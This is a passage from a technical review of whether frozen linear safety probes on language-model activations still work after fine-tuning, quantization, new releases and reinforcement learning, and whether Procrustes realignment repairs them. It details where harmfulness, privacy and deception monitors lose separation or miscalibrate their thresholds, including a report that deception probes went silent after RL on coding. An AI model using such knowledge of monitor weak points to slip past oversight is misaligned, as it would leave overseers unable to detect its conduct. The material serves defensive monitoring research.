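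"Lost" here means that the margin between the classes shrank. Almost all the harmful requests still scored above the harmless ones. The missing margin may also still be there in a form that only a nonlinear probe can detect. Cao and colleagues tested a small neural network as a probe, and it kept 0.51 of its separation, more than the frozen linear probe did. But they froze this probe too, so it is unclear whether a nonlinear probe trained on the new activations would recover the rest.

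Retention was lowest in the last third of the network, but earlier layers also showed a loss. Models with and without weakened refusal began to differ somewhere between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. Among the parts of each layer, the MLP outputs had the lowest median retention, at 0.37, compared with 0.48 for the attention outputs.

### Word cues can make a probe look robust

The probe's AUROC of 0.9987 on the fine-tuned models is less impressive if vocabulary alone is enough to get a similar score. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on word frequencies alone. It separated harmful requests in AdvBench, a public benchmark, from Alpaca's instructions with an AUROC of 0.992. Cao and colleagues' test is similar because 520 of their 720 harmful requests come from AdvBench, although most of their harmless ones come from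 Dolly.

Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi (2026), in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, show how well a probe can perform by relying on such cues. They computed new harmfulness directions at each of 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from the untrained network to the finished chat model. The harmful prompts covered seven categories, such as violence and financial crime, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca.

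AUROC was already very high in the untrained network. Its weights are random, so it can't have learned what harm is. But its activations still depend on which words are in the prompt, so a probe can separate the two classes if they use different words.

Pace and colleagues then had a language model paraphrase the test prompts. At early checkpoints, AUROC for some categories fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed near its maximum even in the untrained network, so the paraphrasing must have left other cues in place.

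Sentence structure is one such cue. The researchers also used test sets from *False Sense of Security* (2025), where each harmless prompt is a harmful one with the harmful content replaced and the sentence structure kept. On these sets, the untrained network scored close to chance, and AUROC generally rose with training. When the harmless prompts were also paraphrased, their structure again differed from that of the harmful ones, and scores at early checkpoints were high again.

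A probe that relies on word cues will probably survive fine-tuning well, because an update rarely stops a model from encoding the words it has just read. High retention then shows only that the model still encodes those words, not that it still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones that use similar words.

Cao and colleagues checked this in two ways. They first repeated the comparison on 202 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with equal word counts. The results hardly changed, which rules out length as the explanation, but not vocabulary. The better check used XSTest, which contains safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and unsafe counterparts. At the request token, median retention was 0.96 where refusal had weakened, but only 0.80 for Ministral-8B. Differences in source and style therefore don't account for all of the robustness.

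### Requests from new sources

The researchers also tested the probes on harmful and harmless requests from datasets they had not used for training. Even before fine-tuning, AUROC at the request token was only 0.83 to 0.96, depending on the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, it was 0.67 to 0.93.

Fine-tuning reduced the separation further. Where refusal had weakened, the frozen probe kept a median of 84% of its separation at the request token and 46% at the template token. If the scores are Gaussian, a probe that starts with an AUROC of 0.83 and keeps 84% of its separation falls to about 0.79. The largest drop in AUROC at the request token was 0.07. The request-token probe is therefore still much more robust than the template-token probe, but fine-tuning does weaken it.

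The thresholds were a bigger problem than fine-tuning. The table shows how often the chat models' probes flagged the new requests before any fine-tuning.

| Probe reads | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless but harmful-looking requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 27–51% | 1–6% |
| Last token of the template | 97–99% | 47–83% |

The probe at the request token best kept its separation between harmful and harmless requests after fine-tuning, but with its original threshold it missed at least half of the new harmful requests in nearly every model. The probe at the template token flagged almost all of them, but it also flagged many harmless requests of a kind that chat models tend to refuse. This fits Zhao, Huang and colleagues' view that the template token reflects refusal. A developer can't choose between the tokens only by how well their probes keep their separation,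 because a probe that hasn't changed may have missed most attacks before fine-tuning too.

### After fine-tuning on harmful data

Fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant answers is a harder test, because it trains the model to ignore whether a request is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues report that this barely changed the harmfulness signal at the request token, even though the models now accepted harmful requests.

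Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on up to 100 harmful examples, enough to remove nearly all refusals, and applied frozen probes to the template token at four depths. Their harmful and harmless prompts came from the same dataset, so vocabulary was less helpful for telling them apart, and the word-frequency classifier's AUROC was only 0.83 to 0.85.

After the models were fine-tuned on 100 examples, the frozen probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.995. These scores are somewhat inflated because Lee and colleagues tested the probes on the same prompts they had used to fit them. In a stricter test on Llama with new prompts, the frozen probes had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94, so the lowest score was barely better than the 0.81 obtained from word frequencies.

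The thresholds worked much less well than the rankings. On equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of the 72 combinations of model, depth and seed. Accuracy tended to be lower when the average score had moved further (rank correlation −0.80).

Lee and colleagues then reset the thresholds using only harmless prompts, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%. This raised accuracy from 60% to 71% in the stricter Llama test. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy after the reset was 96% to 97% at layer 9 but only 63% to 70% at layer 24, on a test set with twice as many harmful prompts as harmless ones. In a Llama model fine-tuned on harmless data, which didn't need a reset, resetting the thresholds lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 points.

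Lee and colleagues also suggest that the ranking survives because most of the ability to separate the prompts comes from pretraining. They fitted new probes to three base models with no safety training, and the probes reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for the corresponding chat models. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can stop a model from refusing harmful requests without removing what it learned about them from the far larger body of pretraining text.

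### Updates that these tests leave out

Cao and colleagues tested short runs of supervised fine-tuning on English data, each starting from a finished chat model. Turning a base model into a chat model may be a much larger step. In OLMo 3 7B, Pace and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction turned more between the base model and the first supervised version than at any other step. They did not establish whether a rotation of the whole space explains this.

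Another test used a reasoning model, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The frozen probe kept all of its separation at the request token. At the template token, where this model begins its reasoning, the probe kept 0.60 to 0.70 of its separation after training on the instruction datasets. The test could not show whether this was related to refusal, because the fine-tuned versions had almost stopped reasoning and their answers were no longer comparable with the original model's.

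The experiments did not include reinforcement learning as an update. Several of the original chat models had already been trained with reinforcement learning, but that shows only that a new probe can be fitted after such training, not that an older probe would still work after it.

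## Which updates, and which monitors, fail most often?

Duan compared four kinds of monitor after quantization and after fine-tuning. Quantization rarely harmed the probes, but fine-tuning often did, and the probe for personal data failed most often. About half of the harmfulness probes also failed after fine-tuning, which seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' results at the last token of the request. Differences in token position, layer and starting accuracy probably explain much of the conflict, though no study has varied them one at a time.

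### Twelve updates to two models

Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks:

- The harmfulness probe separates harmful from harmless prompts in WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset.
- The privacy probe detects whether a text contains personal data.
- The high-stakes probe separates high-stakes from low-stakes situations, using synthetic prompts built from matched templates.
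- The refusal-compliance probe separates XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe ones. Despite its name, its labels describe the prompt and not whether the model refuses, so it is really a second harmfulness probe.

The twelve updates were five kinds of quantization, three LoRA adapters, the same three adapters merged into the weights, and one QLoRA adapter. The LoRA adapters were trained for general instruction following, refusal and safety behaviour, and the removal of personal data from text. For each monitor, Duan tested five frozen probes at each of six layers, each fitted to a different subsample of the training data. Every combination of model, monitor, update, layer and subsample is one cell. Three quantization methods were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 cells.

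Duan set the failure criteria before the full run. A big drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and an operational failure is a final AUROC below 0.70. Probes had to start at 0.75 or higher to count, and all of them did.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
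| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all the quantized models, 1.9% of cells had a big drop. The contrast with fine-tuning holds for any cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07. Within that range, fewer than 7% of quantization cells had a big drop, compared with more than 35% of cells in each fine-tuning family.

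The fine-tuning rates are less precise than the number of cells suggests. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells in the main grid come from only eight trained adapters, four per model. Duan calculated the 95% confidence interval for LoRA, 40% to 47%, as if cells that share an adapter were independent. In a separate check with three training seeds for the safety adapter, the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024.

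The merged adapters are a control. A merged adapter gives the same model as a separate one, apart from rounding, so a difference between them would suggest that the serving software contributes to the failures. The median difference in AUROC was zero, and only 3 of 720 pairs had a big drop in one version but not the other. The change in the weights therefore causes the failures, whether or not the developer merges the adapter.

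Duan also concludes that fine-tuning a quantized model is especially risky, because QLoRA had the highest rate of big drops. But the QLoRA adapter was trained only for safety behaviour, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training. Bakker and Louizos used both methods on the same refusal data and found neither consistently more harmful.

### Personal-data probes fail most

The next table compares the monitors. Its "separation lost" column converts the median AUROCs into d′, assuming Gaussian scores. The fine-tuning column leaves out the quantized models, which account for only 16 of the 768 big drops. That column gives ranges where the published totals don't show which monitors those 16 belonged to.

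| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Separation lost | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 31% | 57% | 82–86% | 28% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 12% | 36% | 50–54% | 4% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 12% | 21% | 31% | 4% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8% | 8–12% | 0% |

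The privacy probe usually had a big drop in AUROC after fine-tuning. The rate of big drops varied sevenfold between monitors, partly because they started at different AUROCs. A probe that starts at 0.993 has to lose about 35% of its separation before its AUROC falls by 0.05, while one that starts at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. The harmfulness and high-stakes probes had different rates of big drops but lost the same share of their separation at the median. The privacy probe was the most fragile on both measures.

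Duan suggests two reasons for the privacy probe's failures. The model may encode narrow details, such as whether a text contains a phone number, along low-variance directions that fine-tuning could easily displace. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the model to remove personal data, but this can't explain most of the failures, because the probe's AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 in each of three updates that Duan examined more closely, including safety training. The harmfulness probe's degradation depended more on the training data. Its AUROC fell mainly after safety training, and by only 0.017 after privacy training.

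The ranking of the probes changes at low false-alarm rates. With the rate fixed at 1%, median recall fell by 12 percentage points for the high-stakes probe, 10 for harmfulness, 7 for privacy and 3 for refusal-compliance. The high-stakes probe lost the most even though its AUROC had barely moved. These figures are noisy because even the larger test sets had only about 150 negative examples each, so a 1% rate allows just one false alarm. At a 5% rate, privacy again lost the most recall, at 14 points. All of these recall figures apply only if the operator has reset the threshold for the new model.

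Refitting the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cells that Duan tested. The information was therefore still linearly available, in a direction that the frozen probe no longer matched. In models whose refusal had weakened, Cao and colleagues recovered less than half of the lost separation at the token before the answer. The difference in measures doesn't explain this, because a probe that falls from an AUROC of 0.946 to 0.846 and then regains 98% of the loss has also regained nearly all of its separation. It may matter more that many of Cao and colleagues' models had started answering harmful requests. Where refusal had held, their refit probes also kept 95% of the original separation.

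### The same prompts, but different results

Bakker and Louizos tested XSTest probes on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B after refusal training on 256 or 512 examples. The table gives the change in AUROC in percentage points, first for 256 examples and then for 512. The standard figures are averages over the same six layers that Duan used.

| Model and update | Standard probe | Anchored probe, one layer at a time | Anchored probe, six layers combined |
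|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA | −9.7 / −8.0 | −6.8 / −4.0 | −3.3 / −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, QLoRA | −9.3 / −9.8 | −7.4 / −7.1 | −4.2 / −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | −8.1 / −5.1 | −13.0 / −6.5 | −0.3 / −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA | −4.8 / −5.8 | −6.7 / −7.5 | −0.1 / −1.2 |

Quantization alone changed the standard probe's AUROC by at most 0.3 points in the 7B model. In the 3B model, it lowered the AUROC by 2.3 to 3.6 points, mostly at one layer.

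An anchored probe takes as input the angles between an activation and the activations of a fixed set of example texts, rather than the activation's coordinates. Anchored probes that combined six layers lost much less accuracy. The anchors alone can't explain this, since anchored probes on single layers did worse than standard ones in the 7B model. Combining layers probably helped, but Bakker and Louizos did not report results for a standard probe on the same six layers combined.

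Their anchored probes also indirectly test for rotation. At first, they compared the updated model's activations with the original model's anchor activations, but they then ran the anchor texts through the updated model as well. If the update had only rotated each layer, this would have restored every angle and the single-layer probes would have lost nothing, but those probes still lost 2.6 to 7.6 points. A pure rotation therefore doesn't explain the losses, although a rotation combined with a shift might, because a shift changes angles measured from the origin.

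Duan's refusal-compliance probe also used XSTest, but its median AUROC fell by only half a point. Part of the gap may come from the summary statistics. Duan's median includes quantization and adapters unrelated to safety, and it doesn't reflect losses confined to a few layers. If four layers lose half a point and two lose 20, the average loss is 7 points but the median is half a point. If all of the XSTest probe's big drops occurred after safety training, they would make up as much as 28% of the safety-training cells, or between one and two layers in six. Results for each layer would show whether this explains the gap.

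The training data probably matter too, but the evidence is mixed. In the three updates Duan examined more closely, the XSTest probe's median loss never exceeded 0.010, even after safety training. But Duan describes the safety training data only as refusal and safety examples, so they may differ from the refusals Bakker and Louizos took from BeaverTails, another safety dataset. Token position is a less likely cause, since Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's setup.

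In a more direct comparison, safety data did more damage than general data. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fine-tuned the base version of Mistral-7B on Alpaca's everyday instructions and, separately, on a safety dataset. They had set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. After 25 training steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times that target with the everyday data and 21 times with the safety data. Safety training had moved harmless prompts towards the harmful side of the probe. XSTest would be especially sensitive to this shift because its safe prompts already sound alarming. But each result comes from a single training run.

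### Why harmfulness probes fail in one study and survive in another

Duan's probe read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt. In Gemma's and Qwen's formats, a marker that closes the user's turn follows the request, usually followed by a header that opens the assistant's turn. Duan doesn't specify whether the prompts included this header, but either way the probe read a template token rather than the last token of the request. If the prompts did include the header, the probe read the position where Cao and colleagues found that probes lost separation.

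Probes on the model's response may be even more fragile. In a check of 12 cells, Duan found that AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on the response and by 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

Token position can't be the whole explanation. Even at the template token, AUROC never fell below 0.981 in Cao and colleagues' 138 models, so none had a big drop by Duan's criterion. Their probes started with much more separation (d′) than Duan's. A probe that starts with a d′ of 8 and keeps 38% of it, the median in models whose refusal had weakened, still has an AUROC of 0.98. If Duan's typical harmfulness probe kept the same share, its AUROC would fall from 0.946 to 0.73. Losing only 22% of its separation would be enough for a big drop.

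Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested requests from new sources. AUROC started lower on these requests, and its largest fall at the last request token would have counted as a big drop in Duan's test.

The choice of dataset doesn't fully explain the conflict either. Shire and Kim also trained harmfulness probes on WildGuardMix, and their AUROC changed by at most 0.005 across eleven updates, several of them much larger than a LoRA run. They averaged activations over many tokens, chose the best layer and the strength of the penalty on large weights, and fitted each probe to 3,200 prompts. Duan used fixed layers and about 600 prompts per probe. Layer choice clearly matters, because AUROC fell by as much as 0.106 at other layers in Shire and Kim's tests of updates to base models. When they read only the last template token instead of averaging, one update lowered AUROC by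 0.048, almost a big drop. They also chose a new layer and penalty for that check, so it doesn't isolate the effect of token position.

Tsatsos found that XSTest probes can still work after very large updates. Tsatsos took probes from four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to each base model's chat version and to a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 800,000 examples. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. The probes used an average of the last eight tokens of the raw prompt, with no template, at layers chosen for how well they separated the classes.

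The direction between the mean safe and unsafe activations had nevertheless turned by 17 to 35 degrees. In the distilled models, directions for 38 properties unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts. The turn alone would have left the frozen probes in those models with 82% to 86% of the class separation, but they kept 88% to 98%. In the earlier two-dimensional example, by contrast, a rotation did more damage than the angle suggested.

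The probes detected more than vocabulary, since their AUROC on XSTest was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a text-only classifier's. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench that sound harmful, so part of the signal that survived fine-tuning was sensitivity to the appearance of harm.

| Study | Tokens read | Layers | Frozen probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | last token of the request | fixed before the updates | never below 0.9987 |
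| Cao and colleagues | last token of the template | fixed before the updates | never below 0.981 |
| Duan, harmfulness | last token of the chat-formatted prompt | six fixed layers | median change −0.024 |
| Bakker and Louizos, fine-tuning | following Duan's setup | average of six layers | −0.048 to −0.098 |
| Tsatsos, XSTest | average of the last eight tokens, no template | best layer on the base model | −0.011 to +0.027 |
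| Shire and Kim | average over the prompt | best layer on the old model | −0.006 to +0.005 |

Probes that read the request's tokens at a well-chosen layer tend to keep their ranking, while probes near the start of the answer are less reliable. Larger updates do not always do more damage, since distillation on 800,000 examples did less than refusal training on 256. Measuring the effect of position would require testing probes at both positions on the same updated models, with prompts hard enough to keep scores from clustering near the maximum.

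### New releases can break the threshold

Developers also replace a model with its next release. Shire and Kim tested 16 such updates and post-training steps between public models, two of them on a second dataset. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model and used the same threshold on the new one. The table shows a selection of the results, with the new false-alarm rate as a multiple of the old one.

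| Update | False-alarm rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | × 17 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | × 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, chat models | × 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Mistral-7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | × 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, chat models | × 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
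| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | × 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised | × 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised to preference-trained | × 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| OLMo-2-7B, preference-trained to final | × 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

None of these probes had failed by Duan's criteria, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. That one test was on the newer Mistral chat model, where the monitor's recall halved while its AUROC fell by only 0.004. Changes in the average and spread of harmless prompts' scores explained most of the change in false-alarm rates. In the later set of nine updates, these score changes predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of the layers tested.

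These releases changed the prompt format as well as the weights. The new Llama chat format adds a default system message, and the OLMo base model read raw text while its supervised version read a chat template. Shire and Kim can't separate the effects of these format changes from those of the new weights. The direction of failure also depends on which token the monitor reads. At the last template token, the Llama chat update more than halved the false-alarm rate instead of doubling it.

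The stable AUROCs suggest that each new release kept much of its predecessor's coordinate system. Models with the same width and depth don't necessarily share one. When Bakker and Louizos moved standard probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which match in both, the probes performed at chance on trivia questions. A new release trained from scratch will probably need a different probe or an explicit mapping between the old and new representations.

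### Reinforcement learning and longer training

The last step in the table is OLMo 2's final training stage, which *Represented but misread* (2026) describes as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning that a program can check whether an answer is right. This stage left the probe's AUROC unchanged and raised the false-alarm rate by only about 6%.

Other evidence also suggests that the first fine-tuning stage after the base model matters most. Shire and Kim summarise a concurrent study, *Fighting the Drift*, which tested frozen probes across supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between frozen and refit probes appeared after the supervised stage. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares directions that represent whether a model is being tested. Across OLMo's supervised, preference-trained and final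 reasoning versions, these directions had cosines of at least 0.998. Their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. The directions were newly fitted, so the cosines don't directly measure a frozen probe's accuracy.

These results may reflect the small size of the updates more than reinforcement learning itself. Tsatsos left reinforcement-learning checkpoints out of the main tests because each prompt's activation had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's. For the distilled models, the similarities were 0.79 to 0.96. A longer reinforcement-learning run, or one that rewards very different behaviour, could change the activations much more.

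Fine-tuning may also affect probes for the model's own conduct differently from probes for harmful requests. *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), a blog post about a study by Taufeeque and colleagues, reports that the AUROC of deception probes fell from 0.991 to 0.376 after reinforcement learning on coding, even though the training did not penalise the model for triggering them.

There still seems to be no direct test of frozen probes across long continued pretraining. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* covers several checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B but trains a new truth probe at each one. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage and 0.105 at the end of the second. Truth became easier for a new probe to read, but these results don't show whether an old probe would still work.

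Probe accuracy on an easy task could miss such changes entirely. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that probe accuracy can reach its ceiling within the first few thousand steps of pretraining. As an alternative, the paper proposes adding noise to the activations and measuring how much the probe can tolerate before its accuracy collapses. This can reveal a shrinking margin while accuracy is still close to perfect.

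## Can aligning the two checkpoints repair a stale probe?

Refitting a stale probe with labels often repairs it, so the updated model must still contain a good linear direction. Realignment is an attempt to find that direction without labels. It repaired every stale probe in the most direct test on updated checkpoints, but that result doesn't show that fine-tuning had rotated the activations. Moving probes between separately trained models is harder, and studies of that problem explain more about which alignments work and why.

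### The procedure

Suppose a probe with direction w and offset b reads one layer at one token.

1. Run the same n anchors through both checkpoints and record the activation that the probe would read, which gives the matrices X (old model) and Y (new model).
2. Subtract each model's own mean activation, x̄ for the old model and x̄′ for the new one.
3. Compute YᵀX and its singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ. The Procrustes map is R = UVᵀ.
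4. Fold the map into the probe: w_new = R w and b_new = b + w · x̄ − w_new · x̄′.
5. Reset the threshold using the new model's scores on harmless traffic.

Step 3 works because the squared distance ‖YR − X‖_F² depends on R only through −2 tr(RᵀYᵀX), so minimizing the distance means maximizing the trace. Substituting the decomposition turns the trace into tr(ZΣ), where Z = VᵀRᵀU is orthogonal. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is largest when Z is the identity, which gives R = UVᵀ.

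*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) uses the same formulas to move a classifier's last layer from one network to another. It always moves the weights and the offset together, because correcting only the weights would shift every score by a constant. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) folds the same kind of map into the weights of the network's next layer rather than into a probe.

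Too few anchor texts leave the rotation R underdetermined. After centring, the activations of 600 texts vary in at most 599 directions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, YᵀX therefore doesn't determine R in the other 3,497, and a standard SVD routine fills them in arbitrarily. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's coordinates, so the sensible default is to leave those directions unchanged. Adding a penalty λ‖R − I‖_F² to the squared distance does this, and the only change to the computation is to take the SVD of YᵀX + λI instead of YᵀX.

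### Duan's repair test

Duan (2026), in *Do Safety Monitors Stay Reliable After an Update?*, tested realignment on 216 cells, using three fine-tuning updates and the main benchmark's two chat models and four monitors. For each model, update and layer, Duan fitted one map for all four monitors, using unlabelled pairs of old and new activations from a separate set of alignment prompts.

Duan then looked for the least demanding repair that worked in each cell. The options, from least to most demanding, were to do nothing, realign, recalibrate the scores, fit a probe on a few labels, or retrain fully. Of the 216 cells, 105 needed no repair. Realignment was enough in the other 111.

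| Monitor | Cells repaired | AUROC lost by the frozen probe | AUROC before the update | AUROC after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 51 of 54 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.855 | 0.853–0.861 |
| Harmfulness | 27 of 54 | 0.017 after privacy training, more after safety training | 0.951 | 0.954–0.958 |
| High-stakes | 24 of 54 | 0.013–0.045 | – | – |
| Refusal-compliance | 9 of 54 | 0.001–0.010 | – | – |

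The count of 111 out of 111 depends on a lenient criterion. Duan counts a probe as repaired if it regains at least half of the lost AUROC or ends above 0.70, so a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.69 would count as repaired at 0.71. Regaining half of the loss can also leave a poor monitor. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. If its AUROC falls to 0.85, it catches 19%, and a repair to 0.90, which Duan would count, raises that to only 30%.

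The AUROCs of the privacy and harmfulness probes returned to their original level, which is much better evidence than the count. However, Duan describes these AUROCs as the "best label-free" values, which suggests that Duan chose among several realignments. If Duan used the test prompts to choose, the AUROCs are slightly too high.

Duan also ran two controls. One replaced the fitted map with a random orthogonal matrix, and the other fitted a map to wrongly paired activations. The probes did much worse with either control than with no map at all, so the repair depended on pairing the activations correctly. The repair must also have changed the probes' directions, because neither a shift nor uniform rescaling affects a linear probe's AUROC.

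But these controls can't show what kind of map was needed. Duan writes the map only as A and doesn't say whether it is orthogonal or a general linear map. The random orthogonal control suggests that A may be orthogonal, but that control would be reasonable for either kind. Because a general linear map can repair a probe after a stretch or a shear as well as after a rotation, the test shows that the drift was recoverable but doesn't establish that it was a rotation.

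It also doesn't show that realignment will always be enough. No linear realignment can beat the best refit probe, and Cao and colleagues found that where refusal had weakened, even refit probes stayed well short of their original separation at the last token before the answer.

### Moving probes between separately trained models

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun tested Procrustes on six models that share no starting weights. The models have 4 to 12 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, which gives 30 ordered pairs. The anchors were 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Every probe read the last token before the answer, 60% of the way through the network, rather than at a layer tuned for each target.

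The models range in width from 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, so square rotations cannot align every pair. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists matching dimensions as a requirement of the standard Procrustes method. Alpman and Altun instead used a rectangular version that preserves distances only within the directions the anchors cover.

They report how much of the AUROC above 0.5 a transferred probe keeps, compared with a probe of the same type trained on the target model. The table gives results for the first 12 pairs, which involve only Qwen and Gemma models. The first three numerical columns are for difference-of-means probes.

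| Task | Target's own probe | Transferred probe | Share of above-chance AUROC kept | Transferred logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless request | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 0.978 |
| XSTest, unsafe or safe prompt | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 0.911 |
| Hard or easy mathematics problem | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.705 |
| True or false answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 0.802 |
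| Sycophancy | 0.781 | 0.707 | about 74% | 0.624 |

The 18 pairs involving Llama or OLMo gave similar results on the first four tasks. Vocabulary alone doesn't explain the transfer. On a public set of jailbreak-related requests, classifiers that read only the text had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.95 for the transferred probes.

The TruthfulQA figure overstates how well the probe transfers, because a difference-of-means probe is not the best probe for that task. The transferred probe reached only 74% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own logistic probe.

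Sycophancy is different because its labels depend on the model's behaviour. A prompt counts as positive if the model changes its answer to agree with the user, so the same prompt can have different labels for two models. To measure the effect of this disagreement, Alpman and Altun ran each source probe on its own model but scored it against the target model's labels. Label disagreement accounted for 31% of the difference-of-means probes' loss on all prompts, and for 98% on prompts where the user's view opposed both models' answers. Alignment cannot correct the loss caused by label disagreement. The same problem could arise after fine-tuning, which may change which prompts make a model sycophantic.

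The choice of anchors also affected the results. Alpman and Altun trained probes on one set of prompt injections (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model) and tested them on another. The median AUROC was 0.781 with anchors from SQuAD alone, and rose to 0.887 with the same number of anchors drawn from prose, code, dialogue and ten other languages. Unlabelled anchors from the task's own domain raised AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.806 to 0.857 across all 30 pairs. Neutral encyclopaedic text evidently doesn't activate all the directions that a monitor relies on.

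### Why flexible maps fit better but transfer worse

A rotation was not the most accurate map between these models. The table compares it with more flexible maps, fitted on up to 20,000 SQuAD sentences. The second column gives the share of variance each map explained on held-out anchors, and the other columns give the AUROC of transferred difference-of-means probes over the first four tasks.

| Map | Variance explained, 20,000 anchors | AUROC, 600 anchors | AUROC, 20,000 anchors |
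|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation with scale | 41% | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| Ridge regression | 66% | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 66% | 0.856 | 0.875 |
| Rotation plus small neural network | 58% | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| Neural network alone | 64% | 0.842 | 0.849 |

Ridge regression fits a general linear map with a penalty on large coefficients, and the kernel version is nonlinear. Both did worse than the rotation even with 20,000 anchors, so too few anchors can't explain the difference.

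Alpman and Altun trace the problem to shrinkage. Take a single direction, where the new coordinate y and the old coordinate x have equal variance and a correlation of r across the anchors. The best least-squares prediction of x is r times y. With a ridge penalty λ, the multiplier becomes

r S / (S + λ)

where S is the sum of squares of y. Shrinking an unpredictable coordinate reduces the error on the anchors. But directions in which the anchors vary little have a small S and usually a low r, so they shrink far more than the others. Across the model pairs, ridge regression multiplied the strongest quarter of directions by 0.88 on average and the weakest quarter by 0.12.

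Shrinkage therefore turns a probe that uses both strong and weak directions toward the strong ones. Suppose w = (0.8, 0.6), where the first coordinate is strong and the second weak. After shrinkage it becomes about (0.70, 0.07). Its angle from the strong axis falls from 37 degrees to 6, so it barely uses the second coordinate. A rotation preserves the balance between the two.

Real probes do use the weaker directions. The strongest quarter of directions accounted for 97% of the anchors' variance, but 20% of the TruthfulQA probes' squared length and 40% of the mathematics probes' lay in the other three quarters. With 20,000 anchors, the rotated probes had an average cosine of 0.43 with the target models' own probes, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for probes transferred with the flexible maps. They differed much less in AUROC, by 2 to 4 points, because very different directions can separate the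 same classes.

The rotation's advantage depends on the anchors. Alpman and Altun also skipped the full map and used ridge regression to predict the old probe's score directly from the new activation. With SQuAD anchors, this did worse than Procrustes, at 0.850 against 0.878. With unlabelled anchors from each task's domain, the two methods were nearly tied, at 0.903 and 0.902. Restricting the map to a rotation seems to help when the anchors don't resemble the monitored traffic, and to matter less when they do.

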